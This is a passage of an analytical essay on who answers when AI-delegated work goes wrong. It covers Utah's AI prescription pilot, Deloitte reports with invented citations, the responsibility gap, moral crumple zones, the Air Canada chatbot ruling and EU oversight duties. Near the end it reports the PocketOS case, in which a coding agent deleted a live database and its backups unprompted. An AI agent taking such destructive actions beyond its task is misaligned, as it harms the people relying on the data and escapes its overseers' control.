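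Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic AI pilot, complaining in a letter of 20 April that the board had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) argues that the pilot already met the normal standard of care because a doctor was reviewing every renewal. That was a good answer for the first phase, but the board was mostly worried about what would come after it.

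Supporters can reply that ordinary renewals aren't very careful either. Doctronic points out in its proposal that doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, and that all but five of Utah's counties have at least some areas short of primary care doctors. A patient who can't get an appointment may stop taking a drug for high blood pressure. An AI that asks about side effects every time could well be safer than a hurried doctor, and Doctronic's AI erred on the side of caution in its first months, but nobody has yet shown that it is safer. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months into the pilot, mentions no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefit.

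The state has since removed a drug for irregular heartbeats from the list and begun an independent evaluation. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) had criticised it for not planning one. After seven months the pilot was still in its first phase, with doctors reviewing renewals, although in July Doctronic had expected to move soon to fully automatic renewals.

Meanwhile, Utah allowed other AI systems to do more. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports three more pilots, one of which covers first prescriptions for acne. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) adds that outsiders will evaluate the new programmes. A good record with renewals is weak evidence about first prescriptions, because a renewal starts from a decision that a doctor has already made. Michelle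 Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, had warned of "scope creep", meaning that a company may change an accepted tool considerably without facing the same scrutiny again (TechTarget, *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*).

### The report that Deloitte partly refunded

Consultants have no equivalent of Rule 11 or a medical licence. Their duties to the client depend mostly on the contract and the firm's own standards. In July 2025 the Australian government published a report it had commissioned from Deloitte for about A$440,000. The report reviewed the computer system used to penalise unemployed people who miss appointments or fail to meet other obligations. The subject is sensitive in Australia because an earlier automated scheme wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients.

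Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a colleague, a law professor, with a book he had never heard of and that seemed to be outside her field. The book didn't exist, and he found other invented references and a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment. Deloitte then checked the report, and in October the government published a corrected version, which disclosed that the team had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to give up the last instalment of its fee.

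A reader in the relevant field spotted the problem from one title, so the missing check would have been easy. Apparently nobody at Deloitte opened every reference before the report went out, and nobody in the government department did so before publishing it. At ten minutes each, checking the roughly 140 entries in the original list would have taken about 23 hours, or around three working days. If an analyst's time cost A$300 an hour, the check would have cost about A$7,000, less than 2 percent of the fee.

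The department maintained that the corrections did not affect the substance of the report or its recommendations. Rudge was not convinced, because the corrected version sometimes replaced one false reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims had not come from any particular source. If a team writes its conclusion before looking for evidence, adding real references later corrects the footnotes but doesn't show that the conclusion is right. The legal brief whose quotation marks were removed had a similar problem.

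Another case followed in November 2025, when a Canadian news site found false citations in a health workforce plan that Deloitte had written for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador for almost C$1.6 million. Deloitte said that it had used AI only to support a small number of citations, and it stood by the recommendations. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of*, reports that a KPMG report on AI also contained many hallucinations, and that GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI text, had warned of a rise in invented citations. These few cases can't show how often consultants make such errors, and outsiders can't check most consulting reports because they never become public.

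### How soon an error shows, and what a check costs

The four arrangements leave errors in different places for different lengths of time.

| Work | When an error tends to show | Who suffers first | Cost of a proper check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Court filing | Within weeks if a case is invented, perhaps never if it is misdescribed | The client, and the opponent who has to check | Less than writing the brief, but still hours |
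| Warning a clinician | Often during the visit | The patient | A short interruption |
| Renewing a prescription | Possibly months later | The patient | Close to the cost of deciding afresh |
| Consulting report | When an outsider reads the references, if anyone does | The client and the people its decisions affect | Little for references, a lot for conclusions |

Law has a safeguard that medicine and consulting lack, because an opponent gains by finding a lawyer's mistakes. But the opponent may have no lawyer or be unable to pay for the search, so the safeguard isn't reliable. In *Lacey*, the retired judge handling the dispute at first found the brief's authorities persuasive. He learned only when he looked them up that two of them didn't exist.

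Checking a brief also takes less time than writing one, but the saving may be smaller than advertisements for legal AI lead a firm to expect. Suppose a brief cites 30 cases. Confirming that they exist takes half an hour, at a minute each. Reading enough of each case to see whether it supports the argument might take 15 minutes, or seven and a half hours in all. If the model saved ten hours of drafting, these checks reduce the saving to two hours. A lawyer who only confirms that the cases exist saves nine and a half hours, but catches only the errors that an opponent would catch most easily.

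Prescription renewals could lose the whole saving, because a doctor who reviews one properly has to ask most of the questions that the AI has already asked. Doctronic was charging $4 for a renewal and $39 for a video visit with a doctor. If a careful review cost a quarter as much as a visit, it would cost almost $10, more than twice the renewal fee. The plan therefore makes financial sense only if doctors eventually stop reviewing most cases, which puts pressure on everyone to find that the early phases went well. An injured patient may not connect the injury with the renewal, since a stroke or a bleed can look like the illness that the drug was treating.

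Penda's tool has much less of this problem because the clinician's work doesn't shrink as confidence in the model grows. A clinic with enough staff would probably do better with a tool like Penda's. The case for Utah's arrangement is strongest where patients would otherwise have no doctor, as with pupils who have no tutor.

A government that buys a consulting report could check it independently of the firm by looking up 20 randomly chosen references before paying the last instalment. This would take a little over three hours. If 14 of the report's 140 references were false, the sample would include at least one of them about 90 percent of the time. One false reference would be reason enough to send the report back. To check the conclusions, the government would also need to ask the consultants for the evidence behind the most important recommendations and have somebody who knows the subject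 read it.

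## Who answers when delegated work goes wrong

Deloitte gave up part of its fee over the false references in its Australian report, and American courts have fined lawyers who cited invented cases in filings. Those outcomes seem fair because somebody could have checked the citations first. Deciding who should answer is harder when an agent makes a mistake in seconds and no person sees it happen.

### The responsibility gap

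Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed. On his account, people are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, meaning they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently. With an ordinary machine, this divides responsibility between the user and the manufacturer. Someone who burns down their house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

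Machines that learn don't fit this division. Matthias imagined an office lift that learns from the building's traffic where to wait. It leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. Nobody pressed a wrong button, and the manufacturer built the learning software correctly. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted the delay, because the lift had since changed its own settings. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap".

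He also explained why an expert can't check everything. One of his examples was a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas that have no senior pathologist. Nobody would need the machine if an expert were available to check each one. Utah's prescription pilot has a similar problem, because it saves little money until doctors stop reviewing most renewals.

Only part of Matthias's argument applies to language models. The lift keeps learning while people use it, but a language model's file stays the same once loaded, so a shop can test the model it is going to run. A refund agent does have two other features that Matthias described. Its neural network stores what it has learned as numbers that nobody can read directly, and it may act where its maker can't see it.

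The usual reply is that somebody chose to deploy the agent. A shop's owner can't predict which refund the agent will get wrong, but can find out that it gets about one in a hundred wrong and decide whether to use it. Similarly, a dog's owner can't predict whom it will bite, but can keep it on a lead. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes a similar proposal from Harvard. The proposal borrows from medieval English law, which put dogs, foxes and wolves in different classes, and would make whoever controls an agent liable for it.

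Matthias had considered a similar reply. He allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without a proper warning. But he thought error statistics were no help, because knowing that 97 percent of lifts work almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that this one will. That is a good argument in the case of the stranded executive, but a weaker one in the case of the buyer, who needs such figures to decide whether to install the lift.

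The reply doesn't remove the gap completely. If the shop tested its agent thoroughly, set sensible limits, and still harmed a customer in a way nobody could have foreseen, perhaps nobody deserves blame. The shop can still owe the customer an explanation and compensation, as it would if a careful clerk had made an honest mistake. Matthias mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together, and much of the difficulty disappears once they are separated.

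### When the nearest worker takes the blame

In practice, people usually find someone to blame, though not always the right person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares some workers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. These workers take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it, and this protects the technology's reputation at their expense.

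One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. The operators had made things worse, but other people had designed the control room, and the managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe that started the accident.

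The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed all 228 people on board, shows how a design can mislead an operator. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. Two of them had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. One of the pilots raised the nose when it needed to be lowered. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors on other planes.

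Operators don't always take the blame. In the mid-1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, because a software fault made it report that it had delivered no dose. Patients sued the manufacturer. Elish notes that the accidents became public only after months of investigation, and that the technicians had almost no way of knowing that anything was wrong. Operators seem more likely to be blamed when an accident makes the news immediately and they could see that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it. Elish's evidence comes from a few famous accidents and the American press coverage of them, so it can't show how often workers are blamed unfairly.

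The problem also occurs in less dramatic forms in office work. Besides the bank staff who had to explain a computer's loan decisions, Lee and colleagues interviewed people whose AI system drew up schedules. SmarterArticles reports that these workers could depart from the schedule, but one felt that doing so was "the decision that needs defending". Such a worker may follow a bad schedule because nobody will ask them to justify following it. SmarterArticles also describes a field study by Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, in which workers' duty to explain AI decisions tended to turn into pressure to accept them.

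### What Air Canada's chatbot promised

The best-known legal case about a company's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". Its answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after the trip.

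Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee quoted a reduced fare of about C$380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule about late applications. Moffatt paid C$794.98 to fly out and C$845.38 to fly back, and applied for the lower fare on 17 November, well within the 90 days. After months of emails, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chat. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The two sides couldn't agree on a refund, and Moffatt brought a claim without a lawyer.

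The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed them a duty of care, that it had negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In his view, the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

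Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule on the other page. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another, and shouldn't have to check them against each other. The airline's last defence relied on its contract terms, but it never supplied the relevant ones. Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees. (The two tickets add up to C$1,640.36. Rivers used C$1,630.36, so the award seems to be C$10 too low.)

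### What the ruling leaves open

*Moffatt* is a sensible decision, but it settles little. A small-claims ruling doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada offered little evidence. The case concerned only wrong information from a chatbot, whereas an agent might cancel the ticket or make a payment. The airline lost because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might win a similar case, and the customer would then bear the loss.

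Lawmakers have closed off some defences. Software Architecture Gathering's *Accountability, Agency, and the Humans Left Holding the Liability* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk, describes a California law, AB 316, that since 1 January 2026 has stopped companies from escaping liability by arguing that their AI acted autonomously. A claimant still has to prove the rest of the case. The abstract also describes a European Union directive, due to take effect in member states by December 2026, that imposes strict liability for defective software. Strict liability means that the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness, which helps in the cases where Matthias thought nobody was to blame.

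Larger disputes are about decisions rather than information. Workday, which sells recruitment software, faces a potential class action covering 1.1 billion rejected job applications. In another American lawsuit, patients allege that the insurer UnitedHealth used a prediction tool to refuse care that their doctors had approved. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says human reviewers made every coverage decision. Neither case depends on a language model, but companies that use agents could offer the same defence. That defence should persuade a court only if the reviewers had a real chance to disagree with the software.

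### What European law expects of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for uses it classes as high-risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes two ways a system can fall into that class. It can be a product that certain EU safety laws already cover, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It can also be used in one of eight listed areas, which include education, employment and the administration of justice. The kitchen goods shop's refund agent is therefore probably not high-risk, but using the same model to rank job applicants probably would be.

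Article 14 requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. In Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias and interpret the system's output. They must also be able to intervene and to disregard, override or reverse that output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

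These duties don't apply yet. The duties for the eight listed areas were to start in August 2026, but in June the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for systems built into regulated products will now apply from 2 August 2028.

Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules describe what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they could do it for each decision. A recruiter might be trained to judge applications and have a button to reverse the model's ranking, but have only ten seconds for each applicant. The Act sets no minimum time, so an employer could satisfy much of its wording and still end up with a moral crumple zone, and the paperwork would make the recruiter easier to blame.

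The Act divides duties among the company that makes the model, the company that builds a system on it, and the organisation that uses the system. Gardhouse and colleagues raise the separate concern that agents make it harder for each of these to know what the others know. The shop doesn't know how the developer trained the model, and the developer has never seen the shop's returns policy. An error could come from the training, the policy, or the combination of the two.

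### Whether to treat agents as decision makers

In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) published their AI panel's responses to the statement that governance "that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail". SmarterArticles reports that 72 percent agreed (21 of the 29 people who answered). Five disagreed and three were neutral.

Most of those in the majority feared that companies would use the idea of an autonomous agent to avoid blame. Amit Shah, who runs Instalily.ai, called this "blame laundering with better vocabulary". Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore pointed out that autonomy in the engineering sense isn't autonomy in the moral or legal sense. Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed with the statement and argued that governance of this kind doesn't necessarily fail. Katia Walsh of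 the investment firm Apollo Global Management would not treat agents as autonomous decision makers when the stakes are high, but thought it might be fine elsewhere.

Some of this disagreement may come from the phrase "autonomous decision maker". Treating an agent as one could mean blaming it instead of the people who deployed it, which few would defend. It could also mean accepting that the agent decides without asking and limiting what it can do, as the shop does when its payment tool rejects any refund above £50. A manager can set such limits and still hold the people who deployed the agent responsible.

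Surveys show that executives easily confuse doing the work with answering for it. BCG reports that 69 percent agreed that "holding agentic AI accountable" for its decisions requires new management approaches, a phrase that assumes the AI is what should be held accountable. This confusion will matter more if organisations delegate as many decisions as they plan to. In a study that BCG (2025) cites, only 10 percent of organisations had given AI decision-making powers, but they expected the figure to reach 35 percent in three years.

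### One named owner for every agent

Organisations are often advised to name one person who answers for each agent. Treescape Technologies' *When AI starts making decisions, who is accountable?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that refunds a purchase after the deadline, although the customer never sent the item back. The fault could lie with the person who set the agent up, the staff who gave it access to payments, or the manager who allowed its use. Treescape recommends settling this in advance by naming a business owner for the agent who understands the process and has the authority to approve the agent's purpose, limits and risks. Enterprise AI World's *Governing the Agents Before They Govern Us* adds that the owner should answer for the agent's behaviour as well as its benefits, and that contracts should state what suppliers owe when the agent causes harm.

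When an agent has a named owner, complaints reach somebody who can act on them, and a manager who will have to explain the agent's mistakes has a reason to refuse a reckless deployment. But both articles give advice and report no results, so they don't show that companies with named owners have fewer accidents or treat customers better.

The objection to naming an accountable person is that it doesn't give that person control. The panel's organisers recommended naming an accountable human for every decision, and also governing the whole system so that developers and deployers share responsibility. SmarterArticles points out that a company can name someone far more easily than it can build a working system of shared responsibility. The person named may then be an employee who signed off on software they didn't design and can't inspect.

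Answering for every decision is also too much for one person, since nobody could properly check all 5,000 that the refund agent makes each day. The owner can fairly answer for the £50 limit and for reading a sample of the results, but not for each refund.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* goes further and recommends that organisations stop looking for a single culprit. Its alternative, "narrative responsibility", is to work out the full story of a failure and divide ownership among the teams involved. This probably describes most accidents more accurately, but it risks the problem the consultant Guy Pearce described, in which everyone shares accountability and nobody acts on it. The shop can avoid both faults by naming a different person for each decision that people make. One person sets the refund limit, another decides what the payment tool can do,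 and a third chooses how many cases to sample.

### A test for fair accountability

A person can fairly answer for delegated work if they could understand what the model was doing, had time to check it, and had the power to stop it. Matthias's conditions for responsibility suggest the first and third requirements, because he held that a person must know the relevant facts and be able to choose differently. Neither is much use without enough time, a point that *Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026) takes from early work on control systems, which found that control fails when a system acts faster than its observer can respond.

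Singapore's IMDA has a similar idea. According to Software Architecture Gathering, the IMDA's "meaningful human control" combines understanding, the ability to intervene, and traceability (being able to reconstruct what happened). Traceability helps an investigator apply the test afterwards, but it doesn't give a reviewer more time.

The test depends on what people could have done, even if they didn't do it. For example, it is fair to hold a lawyer responsible for a case she could have looked up before filing but didn't. Understanding is the hardest of the three to judge, because people don't always know how far a model has influenced them. In a trial in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin), 50 experts followed an agent's randomly assigned preference on 86 percent of analytical decisions, and few mentioned the agent when they explained their choices.

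PocketOS, whose coding agent deleted its database, is a good case for the test because several people's decisions led to the loss.

| Decision | Whose it was | Could they understand it? | Did they have time? | Could they stop or change it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deleting the database | The agent's, with Crane as its user | No, nobody had asked for a deletion | No, it took nine seconds | No, it took effect at once |
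| Leaving a powerful token where the agent could find it | Crane's | Only partly, since he didn't know it allowed deletions | Yes | Yes |
| Keeping no recent backup elsewhere | PocketOS's | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Letting software delete live data and its backups without delay | Railway's | Yes | Yes | Yes, and it later added a delay |

Crane, the founder of PocketOS, can't fairly be blamed for the deletion itself, but the company can be blamed for the missing backup. Railway, which hosted the data, most clearly meets the test for responsibility, because it designed the deletion process and had ample time to change it. Cursor and Anthropic, which supplied the agent and its model, are harder to judge. They could foresee that a coding agent would sometimes run a destructive command, but they couldn't foresee this particular one. If an employee had been running the agent that day, a manager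 might well have blamed only the employee, who would have had even less control than Crane.

### What remains for the organisation

A worker who fails the test shouldn't take the blame, but the customer still has a loss. Most of the car rental firms that relied on PocketOS had presumably never heard of Railway, so PocketOS had to help them whether or not anyone there was at fault. It might try to recover its costs from its suppliers, but *Governing AI Agents* (Mohanty, 2026) finds no settled framework for dividing liability among the companies behind an agent. A company that wants a supplier to share its losses should therefore put that in the contract before the agent starts work.

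The test could also be abused. A company might give its reviewers so little information, time and power that none of them could ever be blamed, and then present each accident as nobody's fault. But a manager who arranged the work so that reviewers get five seconds for each refund can fairly answer for that arrangement. The manager can't judge the individual refunds, but they understood the arrangement, had weeks to work out that five seconds wasn't enough, and could have changed it.

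The reason for failing the test also shows the organisation what to fix. A reviewer who can't understand the cases needs the original records or more training. One who has no time needs fewer cases, and one who can't stop the agent needs a way to do so. An organisation that can't make any of these changes would be paying the reviewer mainly to take the blame, so it should narrow what the agent may do, or admit that nobody checks the decisions and remove the reviewer's name from them.

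Some harm will remain that nobody could have foreseen or stopped. Matthias observed that society already spreads the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance. A business can do the same on a smaller scale by setting money aside for its agent's mistakes or insuring against them. If it can do neither, its customers will bear the losses, so it should give the agent less authority.
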